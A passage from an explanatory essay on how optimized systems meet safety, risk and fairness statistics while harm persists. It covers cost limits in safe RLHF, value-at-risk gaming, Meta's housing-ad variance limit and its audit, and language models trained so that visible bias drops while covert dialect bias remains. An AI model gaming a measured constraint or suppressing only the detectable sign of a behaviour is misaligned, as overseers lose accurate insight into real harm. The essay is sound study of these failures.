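| Alpaca-7B, original | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, original | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
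| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Alpaca results fit the idea of compensation well. RePO and Safe RLHF reached similar average costs, but Safe RLHF left more than twice as many unsafe answers (9.4% against 3.9%). Helpfulness, as measured by the reward model, rose slightly with RePO and fell slightly with Safe RLHF. The Llama results are harder to interpret because RePO reached a much lower average cost and used a learning rate two and a half times as high.

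GPT-4 graded answers to a different set of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable. Still, it rated 28% of the answers from the RePO version of Alpaca as unsafe. Applying a limit to every answer removes the effect of averaging, but which answers count as harmful still depends on the cost model.

Chittepu and colleagues had a similar starting point in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, a version of Qwen2.5-3B whose average cost was close to zero although only 55% of its answers were safe. Their method compares the trained model's costs with the starting model's at each percentile, and the user chooses which percentiles get the most weight. A limit on the average alone raised the share of safe answers to 93%. Putting all the weight on the worst cases raised the share to 97%. Concentrating the weight around a single percentile gave 88%, with large differences between runs.

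The same cost model both trained and graded these systems. When GPT-4o-mini judged their answers to a separate set of harmful prompts, the version weighted towards the worst cases beat Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts, lost on 25% and tied on the rest. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

This method's constraint adds up the improvements at different percentiles and leaves out any percentile where the new model is worse than the old one. A large improvement among fairly harmless answers could therefore satisfy an evenly weighted constraint while the worst answers got worse. The method guarantees the full reduction in risk only if no percentile that carries weight gets worse, and the constraint doesn't ensure this. Chittepu and colleagues report that any such worsening typically shrinks towards zero by the end of training.

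### Limits on a percentile

A percentile limit restricts how often harm exceeds some level, so extremely safe cases cannot offset harmful ones. Finance has the longest experience with such limits. A portfolio's *value at risk* is the loss it has only a given small chance of exceeding over a set period. If a bank sets a 99% value-at-risk limit of 5, the chance of losing more than 5 must be at most 1%.

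Suppose a trader can choose between two positions, each of which either loses a fixed amount or loses nothing:

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss | 2% | 0.9% |
| Size of the loss | 8 | 100 |
| Meets the 99% limit of 5 | No | Yes |
| Expected loss | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| Mean loss in the worst 1% of cases | 8 | 90 |

A trader who switches from position A to position B now complies with the limit, but the expected loss is more than five times as high. Position B would still comply if its possible loss were a million, because the limit restricts only how often losses above 5 occur.

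Even a cautious investor can end up with something like Position B. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied an ordinary risk-averse investor who wants to do well by the end of some period. The investor must keep the probability of finishing with less than a set level of wealth, the floor, at or below α. In their model the investor can insure against any market outcome, but insurance against the worst outcomes costs the most.

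The investor's best plan is to leave the worst outcomes, with a total probability of exactly α, uninsured. The investor buys just enough insurance against moderately bad outcomes to finish at the floor. Paying for this insurance leaves the investor with less wealth in both the good outcomes and the worst ones. The limit makes losses less frequent, but the investor loses more in a crash than an identical investor with no limit.

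The increase was small in Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, where crash losses were 101% to 110% of those without a limit. They also proposed a limit on the expected size of losses below the floor, which leads the investor to partly insure the worst outcomes too. Crash losses under the percentile limit were often two to ten times those under this other limit, although the ratio depends on how tightly each limit is set. Basak and Shapiro also found that an investor at risk of finishing below the floor may hold more stock than an unrestricted investor would, to try to get back above it.

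The result depends partly on how markets behave. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* allows for sudden price jumps and finds that they lead the investor to insure against all large losses, which reduces the problem. However, an investor who underestimates the jumps will breach the limit. Some earlier work found that value-at-risk limits do better when a firm keeps recalculating them as conditions change, but Basak and Shapiro report that the same basic pattern remains when the limit applies repeatedly.

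Bank regulators came to share the concern. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, reviewed its rules after the financial crisis of 2007–09. According to its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), value at risk left out losses with less than a 1% probability, and so created "perverse incentives" to hold positions that were safe in normal conditions but carried rare, severe risks. The note does not measure how often banks acted on these incentives.

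### The mean of the worst cases

The Basel Committee replaced value at risk with *expected shortfall*, which is the mean loss in some worst fraction of cases. For the two positions above, the mean loss in the worst 1% of cases is 8 for A and 90 for B, so a limit of 5 would rule out both. Researchers have begun to use the same measure, under the name *conditional value at risk*, to train language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that maximizes the average reward over the worst fraction of a model's answers instead of all of them.

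Limiting the mean of the worst 1% of outcomes is clearly better than limiting a percentile, but an optimizer can still exploit the limit because the mean is an average. Suppose this mean must be no worse than a loss of 5. A trader arranges to gain 10 in almost every outcome and to suffer a huge loss in one outcome in a thousand. The worst 1% of outcomes then consists of nine gains of 10 for every huge loss. The limit permits a huge loss of 140, because (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 140) = −5. If the huge loss is ten times rarer, it can be 1,490.

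Armstrong and Brigo proved in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017) that a limit on expected shortfall can fail completely. Their result covers traders who care less and less about each further unit of loss, such as a trader with limited liability who collects a bonus in good years and can lose no more than a job in bad ones. In standard models of the options market, such a trader can do just as well with the limit as without it. The trader keeps expected shortfall within the limit by making catastrophic losses rarer but larger, and the bank bears the extra loss.

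The proof also requires that the trader can sell, at a high price, a promise to pay out in the worst outcomes, which funds the trader's gains in all other outcomes. An optimizer whose objective has no term for harm resembles this trader in that its reward doesn't depend on how bad a failure is. But it has a reason to make rare failures worse only if doing so earns it more reward, and outside finance it may not.

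A limit on expected shortfall can still be useful. If gains count as zero, so that they cannot offset losses, a limit of 5 on the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes means that those outcomes add at most 0.05 to the expected loss. That may be enough for minor injuries, where the total harm is roughly what matters. It is less reassuring for an unrecoverable disaster, because the limit still allows larger losses as they become less likely.

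Armstrong and Brigo suggest limiting an average that counts gains as zero and large losses more than proportionally. If losses are squared, for example, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 140 adds 19.6 to the average, while a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 1,490 adds 222. Making a loss rarer and larger therefore no longer keeps it within the limit. They prove that such limits can restrain even a trader with limited liability, under fairly modest conditions on the market.

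### Policies that look safer than they are

All of these limits are harder to enforce when the optimizer has to estimate costs. Suppose the parcel company's program compares 100 schedules, each with a true cost of 5, against a limit of 3. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one schedule has about a 2% chance of appearing to meet the limit, but the chance that at least one does is about 90%.

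The true cost is 5 in every case. If the program picks the schedule with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 2.5 on average, or about 1.8 with 1,000 schedules to choose from. Picking the lowest estimate makes it consistently too low, even though the errors in the individual estimates are unbiased.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) identify the underestimation of costs as a major cause of breaches during training. When a system exceeds its limit, the algorithm pushes it towards actions with low estimated cost, many of which have low estimates only because of error. The algorithm then uses these estimates to estimate the cost of the steps that lead up to those actions, so the error spreads. Dangerous states begin to look safe, and the system enters them in search of reward.

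Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates from two standard algorithms with the actual cost averaged over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low across several tasks. Their own method stores unsafe states that the system has already visited and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. They report far fewer breaches with this method, at a similar level of reward. Because the method relies on past states, it gives less help with dangers unlike any the system has met.

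Greater capability could increase this bias, because a wider search produces more estimates to choose from, or reduce it, because a better model of the world makes the errors smaller. Testing the chosen policy on fresh data, as HC-RLHF does, removes the effect of selection from the final check.

### Limits on every case

The strictest alternative is to require that no single case be harmful. RePO aims for this but enforces it with a penalty, and about 4% of its Alpaca model's answers were still unsafe by the cost model's own standard.

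In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) keep the limit on the average harm score. They argue that a limit on each answer would make training brittle, since it would depend on the worst violation among all possible answers. Their method replaces the changing weight λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average exceeds the limit. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, the best solution exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen amount. This controls the average better, but answers with low harm scores can still offset answers with high ones.

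A limit on each answer also requires the cost model to judge each answer correctly, whereas some errors cancel out in an average. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts too strongly to certain keywords. It rated a reply to a novelist as unsafe, although the reply said only that picking a lock requires a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. Their replacement model agrees with human judgments of safety about 92% of the time. If it alone determined which answers were allowed, it would still reject some harmless ones and let some harmful ones through.

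### How many trials it takes

Even with a perfect judge of harm, testers have to check that harmful cases are rare enough. Suppose they run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A system that answers a million questions a day could still fail about a thousand times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

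An ordinary average takes fewer trials to check when harms are common and moderate in size, because every trial contributes to it. The mean of the worst 1% depends on only 30 of the 3,000 trials. If a catastrophe happens once in 10,000 cases, there is a 74% chance that it won't occur in 3,000 trials. Every statistic in this section will then look better than it should.

The t-test that Seldonian algorithms often use would give no warning, because it estimates uncertainty from the spread of the sample, and a sample without the catastrophe has too little spread. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid, but if losses can range from 0 to 1,500, it adds about 34 to the sample average after 3,000 trials, so it cannot show that the true average is below 5.

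Ruling out a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials. A trader who makes catastrophes rarer and larger to stay within an expected-shortfall limit therefore also makes them harder for a tester to find.

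## Group fairness statistics, with Meta's housing ads as the main case

Averages can hide harm to particular groups of people, just as they can hide harm on particular occasions. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from Black men, Black women, white men and white women. It approves every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It has approved half the men, half the women, half the Black applicants and half the white applicants. An inspector who compares approval rates by sex and by race separately will find no gap, even though the lender rejected every Black woman and every white man.

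*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2018) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. A lender can produce it without meaning to. Suppose the lender can fund only half its applicants, its software must equalise approval rates by race and by sex, and Black men and white women happen to be the most profitable borrowers. Approving only those two groups satisfies both limits without reducing the lender's profit.

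### Checking every subgroup

The obvious remedy is to check the four groups separately, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of characteristics. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 59,048 possible groups besides the whole population. Many of them contain very few people, so their approval rates are mostly noise.

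Kearns and colleagues therefore weight each gap by the size of the group. For approval rates, every group g in a chosen collection must satisfy

(share of people in g) × |approval rate in g − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. For the Black women in the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, so a tolerance of 0.01 would expose the problem. The weighting has a price, though. If a group made up 1% of applicants and the lender rejected all of them, the left side would be only 0.005, which is within the same tolerance.

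Kearns and colleagues turned the audit into a prediction problem so that an auditor could find the worst-treated group without listing every group. If a group does unusually badly, knowing whether someone belongs to it helps predict the lender's decision. An auditor can therefore train a model to predict decisions from people's protected characteristics, and a model that does better than chance picks out a group with a gap. Kearns and colleagues proved that the audit is essentially as hard as this kind of prediction, so it can be intractable in the worst case, although ordinary machine learning tools often work in practice.

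Their training method is a game between a learner and an auditor. The learner proposes the most accurate classifier it can find, the auditor finds the group with the largest violation, and the learner then searches again with a penalty for that violation. If each side can solve its prediction problem, the game converges on the best solution that satisfies the limit for every group in the collection. This solution may be a random choice among several classifiers. A related condition, multicalibration, requires predicted probabilities to be accurate within every subgroup.

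The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often met the limits for each characteristic alone but left substantial violations for combinations of characteristics. Even checking every subgroup covers only the measured decisions, so it can miss a bias that appears only in other situations, or a loan that ruins the borrower two years later.

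### The limit on Meta's housing ads

The best-documented example of a group fairness statistic in force on a large system comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the *Settlement Agreement* with the US government, the case began in August 2018 with an official complaint that Meta's handling of housing ads broke the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. The Justice Department sued in June 2022, alleging that Meta had intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and that its algorithms affected protected groups differently. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the same month. It paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054 and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads.

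An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, such as adults in a certain city. Whenever one of those people is about to see an ad, Meta's software holds an auction among the ads that could fill the space. A prediction of whether the person will click helps decide the winner. An ad open to all adults in the city may therefore go mostly to one sex or one race, even if the advertiser didn't ask for that.

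The settlement limits the mismatch between the people who could see an ad and the people who do:

V = ½ · Σ |e_g − d_g|

Here e_g is group g's share of the eligible audience, with each person weighted by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past thirty days, and d_g is the group's share of the ad's *impressions*, the times the ad appeared on somebody's screen. The sum runs over all groups. V, which Meta calls the "variance" (not the usual statistical variance), is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two distributions match. If men and women each make up half the eligible audience but receive 40% and 60% of the impressions, V is 10%.

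Meta calculates V once for sex, which users report themselves, and once for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes. The agreement then sets targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose V is within a threshold. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the final targets and the results for May to August 2024:

| | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
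|---|---|---|---|---|
| V for sex within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| V for sex within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| V for race within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| V for race within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted as independent reviewer, recalculated the results from totals Meta supplied and got identical figures. It had no access to individual users' records, so it also tested Meta's procedure on synthetic data for ten million users. On this evidence, Meta met the constraint with some room to spare.

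The formula protects small groups poorly. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other. If Black users' share of impressions falls by two thirds, to 5%, and white users' share rises to 70%, V is exactly 10%, so the ad still counts as compliant.

The four-group problem also applies here, because Meta calculates V for sex and race separately. An ad shown only to Black men and white women could have a V of zero on both. Guidehouse could not have detected this, because the data it received listed each ad's impressions by sex and by race but not by the two together. There is no evidence that Meta's housing ads were skewed in this way.

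### How Meta adjusts the bids

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gave Meta's own account of the software it built, the Variance Reduction System (VRS). In each auction, an ad competes with the total

(advertiser's bid × multiplier) + quality score

and the VRS sets the multiplier. Its controller receives a numerical summary of the user's activity, which leaves out sex and race, and the latest information on which groups are seeing too little or too much of the ad. Then it decides whether to raise the bid for this user. Meta updates the group counts only after each batch of impressions, and adds random noise to them, to protect users' privacy.

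The training reward is the number of impressions that went to under-served groups minus the number to over-served groups. Because the controller never receives the user's sex or race, it has to learn which patterns of activity go with which group. Meta trained one controller for sex and another for race. The system combines them by a simple vote and makes no adjustment if they disagree.

The system raises bids by a fixed multiplier, which past data suggested would take the ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. A second version also lowers the bid whenever the first would have left it unchanged, by enough to send the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions on Meta's live ads for two weeks. The first version cut the share of ads with V above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The second cut it by 76% for sex and 54% for race.

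Timmaraju and colleagues acknowledge that even experts disagree about what fairness should mean in particular settings. They defend the eligible audience as a baseline because Meta already restricts how housing advertisers can target, and because the ranking algorithms don't affect it. Writing for Meta in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, Cormican (2022) also described the aim as making the audience that sees a housing ad more closely reflect the eligible one. But this baseline carries over any imbalance in the advertiser's own choices. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white suburb, an ad that reaches mostly white people will have a low V.

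### What an outside audit found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the VRS as ordinary advertisers. They bought each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and once without it. Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label, so the six ads were for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service.

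They drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, in batches of 30,000 people with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20. They tested all six ads for race and for sex on three audiences, which gave 36 pairs. The two ads in a pair went to separate audiences so they would not bid against each other.

The VRS reduced V. In all 18 tests for race, V was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. For sex, there was less to correct, since V was below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests even without the VRS.

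On average, switching on the VRS also lowered the number of different people who saw an ad by 9.82% and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, because every ad had the same budget. If $20 reaches 9.82% fewer people, the cost per person rises by about 11%.

Imana and colleagues then looked at who had lost out, using the hair-product ad, which Meta's ordinary system showed mostly to Black users and to women. In four of the six pairs, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth pair, the number reached fell substantially in one group and did not rise by as much in the other. Here the system was correcting an imbalance that favoured Black users. V is the same whichever group is ahead, so a limit on it restrains an ad that reaches many Black users as much as one that reaches few.

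The audit has weaknesses. None of its ads was for housing, and different advertisers may have been competing for the two audiences in a pair. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible ratios that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average delivery of their own VRS ads. This method alone would tend to make the VRS look accurate, since it compares those ads with their own average. But they got nearly the same ratios from the share of each group that Meta could match to real accounts. The loss of reach doesn't depend on these estimates.

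### What the terms allow and what Meta did

Imana and colleagues also examined the settlement's terms and found three gaps. For each gap, what a company could do under the terms is separate from what the audit found Meta doing.

The agreement counts impressions instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman, each sex has half the impressions. With an evenly split eligible audience, V is zero even though 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad. The audit found that fewer people saw the ads, but it did not find that Meta was repeating ads to the same people to even out the count.

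The coverage targets also treat every ad above the minimum size alike, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. For race, 19% of the larger ads may exceed the 10% threshold. Like value at risk, the targets limit how often ads exceed the threshold but not by how much. A company could meet them by keeping small ads within the threshold and letting the largest ones exceed it.

To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues analysed about 32,900 political ads from Meta's public archive, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, whereas a random 19% would account for about 19%. These figures apply to housing ads only if the sizes of housing ads vary in a similar way. They also show only what could happen, and there is no evidence that Meta exempted its large advertisers. The Justice Department announced in January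 2023 that the VRS would operate on all housing ads. The audit used only small campaigns, so it can't show whether the system works as well on large ones.

The coverage targets still don't stop a company from achieving equality by showing an ad to fewer people. The audit found this effect, at least for the hair-product ad and on a small scale. That doesn't mean Meta intended it. The reward that Timmaraju and colleagues describe includes neither the number of different people reached nor the advertiser's cost, so the controller wasn't rewarded for protecting either.

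Whether the limit protected anyone depends on which harm it was meant to reduce. The audit suggests that it prevented much of the steering of ads towards one race by Meta's software. But a lower V does not mean that more people heard about homes they could have rented.

These gaps were in the terms from the start and did not depend on Meta's software becoming more capable. Nobody has compared the reach of ads under a weaker and a stronger controller. The closest comparison is Meta's own, between two versions of its controller. Adding the ability to lower bids improved the measured number, but the figures for that comparison are for V and would not show a loss of reach. The case is therefore evidence that a satisfied statistic can leave out something important, but we can't tell from it whether a better optimizer would have made matters worse.

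### A simpler way to meet the same limit

Fairness did not require the loss of reach. In another 36 experiments, Imana and colleagues divided each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the results with those of a single VRS campaign. In the great majority of experiments, for each race and each sex, the divided budget reached more people at a lower cost per person.

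Dividing the budget also directly addresses the four-group problem, because each subgroup has its own budget. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and separate campaigns become impractical as the number of characteristics grows. Housing advertisers could not divide the budget themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options directly related to protected characteristics. Meta would have to do it for them, using the same estimates of race that it uses for the VRS. Imana and colleagues offer the method as proof that something better than the VRS exists, not as a finished replacement.

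They also proposed changing the terms. Regulators could calculate V from the people reached, and set separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns so that a company could not leave out the largest. The reviewer could check whether the ads that miss the threshold are unusually large.

### When the oversight was due to end

The court's oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026, and Meta had agreed to produce a compliance report every four months until then. The Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the latest revised in December 2024. It is unclear whether Meta kept the VRS running after 27 June 2026.

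In September 2026 Meta's help pages still had special rules for housing ads, according to copies kept by ConductAtlas (2026). That doesn't settle the question, because Meta had been identifying housing ads since an earlier settlement in 2019, before the VRS existed.

Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to ads for jobs and credit, where no court had set a limit, so the audit gives some idea of how the system behaves without a binding target. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label on three audiences. Without the VRS, 60–65% of its impressions went to Black users. The share was 43–44% with the housing label, close to the estimated eligible share of 42%, but 55–60% with the employment and credit labels, where V stayed above 10%. This is only one ad, but it suggests that the housing results depended a good deal on the legal targets as well as the software.

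### Levelling down

Achieving equality by reaching fewer people is an example of "levelling down", where a system becomes fairer by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-off groups down to the level of the worst off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many current fairness measures lead to levelling down.

The reason is easy to see in the form of the constraint. If a and b are the results for two groups, a typical fairness limit is

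|a − b| ≤ ε

and an optimizer can satisfy it by raising the lower number or by lowering the higher one. Suppose a program that reads medical scans finds 90% of tumours in one group of patients and 80% in another. If its developers make it miss more tumours in the first group until both figures are 80%, the gap disappears. For every 1,000 tumours in the first group, the program now misses 100 more, and nobody in the second group is any better off.

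Whether an optimizer closes the gap by raising the lower figure or lowering the higher one depends on its objective and on what it can change. An objective that also rewards accuracy favours raising the lower figure, but that may require better scans or more data from the second group. Lowering the higher figure only requires ignoring useful information, and a training algorithm limited to the existing data may have no other way to close the gap. A more capable optimizer could do better if it can find improvements that a weaker one missed. Budget splitting is one such improvement, since it reached more people in every group than the VRS did.

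Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell trace the problem to what developers measure. Developers who measure fairness only by how results are distributed between groups can correct only that distribution, and they end up with what the paper calls "strict egalitarianism by default". This conflicts with the field's apparent purpose of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups. Levelling down might sometimes be justified, but the paper finds that researchers do not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it. The paper proposes a framework based on harms instead.

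Levelling down may have some justification for housing ads, because only one household can rent a given flat. If fewer people from the favoured group see the ad, people from the other group who see it face less competition, even if there are no more of them than before. So when something is scarce, a group's share of the audience matters as well as the number of people reached. The argument is much weaker for medical scans, because finding one patient's tumour doesn't disadvantage another patient.

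Designers who want to rule out levelling down can set a minimum as well as limiting the gap. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the VRS not reduce an ad's total impressions. Requiring the ad to reach a minimum number of different people in each group would be stricter, because a company can keep total impressions steady by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users.

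## Training away the visible sign of a behaviour

Meta could count ad impressions directly, but much harmful behaviour is hard to observe, so developers often count a visible sign of it. Once training discourages the sign, the count may fall because the behaviour has become rarer or because it produces the sign less often.

Suppose the parcel company wants fewer near misses on the road. It asks drivers to report each one and pays a bonus to depots with few reports. At one depot, reports fall from 100 a month to 40. The number of reports is

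reports = near misses × share reported

If drivers reported every near miss at the start, the depot may now have 40 near misses and report them all, or it may still have 100 and report only 40. The company pays the same bonus in both cases.

Drivers have to slow down and deliver fewer parcels to avoid near misses, but they can leave a form blank without slowing down. Training can have a similar effect. It strengthens whatever has scored well, so if a behaviour earns reward and its visible sign brings a penalty, the highest-scoring answers are those with the behaviour but without the sign. The model doesn't need to know how anyone measures it. If the sign is sometimes missing by chance, training can strengthen the answers that lack it. This is a separate problem from a model recognising a test and behaving differently during it.

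Penalising the visible sign of a behaviour can also reduce the behaviour itself. If drivers cannot speed without the tracker recording it, penalising recorded speeding reduces speeding. The result depends on how easily the behaviour can occur without the sign, which cannot be determined by counting how often the sign appears.

### Racial bias when nobody mentions race

The best-known example concerns racial bias in language models. Developers commonly test for it by naming a group and looking at what the model writes about that group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues looked for bias that appears when a text never mentions race but is written in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar (*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, 2024).

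They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up", translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared how likely a model was to continue with adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". Both tweets in a pair mean the same thing, so any difference comes from the dialect. Because people who speak different dialects may also write about different things, the researchers repeated the test with unpaired tweets and got similar results.

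They called bias triggered by dialect "covert" and bias triggered by naming the group "overt". The two could differ greatly. GPT-4 associated African Americans most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" when a prompt named them, but it associated speakers of the dialect most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

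The researchers then asked the models to make decisions. Across twelve model versions, the jobs the models most associated with African American English included cook, soldier and guard, while those they least associated with it included psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These trials are unrealistic, but the tasks show that dialect affected the models' decisions as well as their choice of adjectives.

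Larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones and had more favourable overt associations, but their covert stereotypes were stronger. To study human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with it. They rated how favourable the models' associations were on a scale from −2 to 2:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
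|---|---|---|
| The prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| The prompt contains African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations improved a great deal, but the change in the covert ones was too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because developers know about overt racism and so filter it out of training data and mark it down in feedback, while no step in the usual process addresses covert racism.

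The experiment does not fully support the paper's further conclusion that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. It compared only one pair of models, which may have differed in ways other than their training on human feedback. "Conceal" also implies that a single attitude produces both sets of answers. The models might instead have learned separate associations with the group's name and with its dialect, and human feedback might have changed only the first. Either way, a developer who tracked only overt bias would have been wrong to think that the problem had gone away.

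### What tests of newer models found

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Ten of the twelve model versions had three billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One experiment used short biographies that differed only in the person's first name, and the other used texts that differed only in dialect. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was hireable.

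All 19 models rated people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. This reverses the usual finding for human employers, who call back applicants with minority names less often. But all 19 rated people hireable less often when the text was in African American English, by 30.5 points on average. If a regulator limited the gap in hireability between Black and white names to five points, much like the group fairness limits above, the average model would comply even though its gap between dialects was six times the limit.

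Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the form of hiring bias that is easiest to audit. Anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" in an application and compare the answers, but dialect is harder to test. The correction also seems narrow, since 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. But Törnberg tested only finished models, without earlier versions for comparison, so the study cannot establish that training caused the difference. The dialect result for hireability also rests on only 15 pairs of texts. Part of the dialect gap may reflect what the models have learned about formality in job applications, though applicants could still lose jobs because of it.

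Abdullah and Orji (2026) found much smaller effects in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They used 260 sentences to measure the probability that ten open-weight models assigned to adjectives that might matter to a landlord, neighbour or roommate. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after a sentence in African American English than after the same sentence in standard English. When the prompt was about choosing a roommate, all ten models gave negative adjectives a higher probability after the African American English version.

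As a check, Abdullah and Orji compared "the person who likes red" with "the person who likes blue". Even this trivial change moved the probabilities, and the effect of dialect was only modestly larger. African American English also raised the probabilities of some opposites together, such as "dirty" and "clean" in the roommate prompts. This kind of test therefore picks up a fair amount of noise along with any stereotype.

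The measure may also reflect unfamiliarity with a dialect. The study included two kinds of Nigerian English, and across all four varieties, the harder the text was for a model to predict, the more negative the adjectives were. Four data points are too few to establish this explanation, and the earlier trend with size is evidence against it, since larger models were better at reading African American English but had stronger covert stereotypes.

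*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that models show less bias when the cue is explicit. Three models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated standard English versions more favourably than dialect versions, and the gap grew when they saw both versions of a tweet together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Labelling each tweet with its dialect often widened the gap further in these comparisons, but when the models rated tweets one at a time, the label had less effect or narrowed the gap.

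The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect. Developers may have trained models to speak well of African Americans without training them to treat the label "African American Vernacular English" with the same care. If so, the improvement is tied to an even narrower set of words than the earlier study suggested.

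An explicit mention of race can also lead to worse treatment. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models short writing tasks based on Wikipedia. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, and almost never refused when the instructions were in African American English. The dialect prompts were artificial, and the study measured service to users, whereas the other studies measured judgments of speakers. But it too suggests that safety training makes models respond to explicit words more than to the meaning of the request.

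The same preference can look different under two measures. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examined how six models continue a text written in African American English. All six gave a higher probability to a continuation in standard English. When they had to choose between two continuations, most still favoured standard English, but Gemma-3 picked African American English 63.4% of the time. A developer who looked only at the choices would think that Gemma-3 did not favour standard English.

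### Training on the dialect gap itself

If developers reduced overt bias by training against it, they could try training against covert bias too. Kondapally and colleagues did this with LLaMA-3.1-8B. They recorded the model's rating of each tweet in standard English, then trained it to give the African American English version the same rating. They tested the same model before and after, which shows the effect of such training more directly than comparing finished products does.

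During training, the model rated tweets one at a time. When it was tested the same way, the average gap narrowed for about half of the twelve traits and widened for others. When it rated both versions of a tweet side by side, the gap widened for eight of the twelve, though most of the changes were small. So the training only partly removed the sign it targeted, and the improvement mostly did not carry over to a closely related test. This looks more like a failure to generalise than concealment. A different training method might do better. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better than training, but the results varied a lot with the wording.

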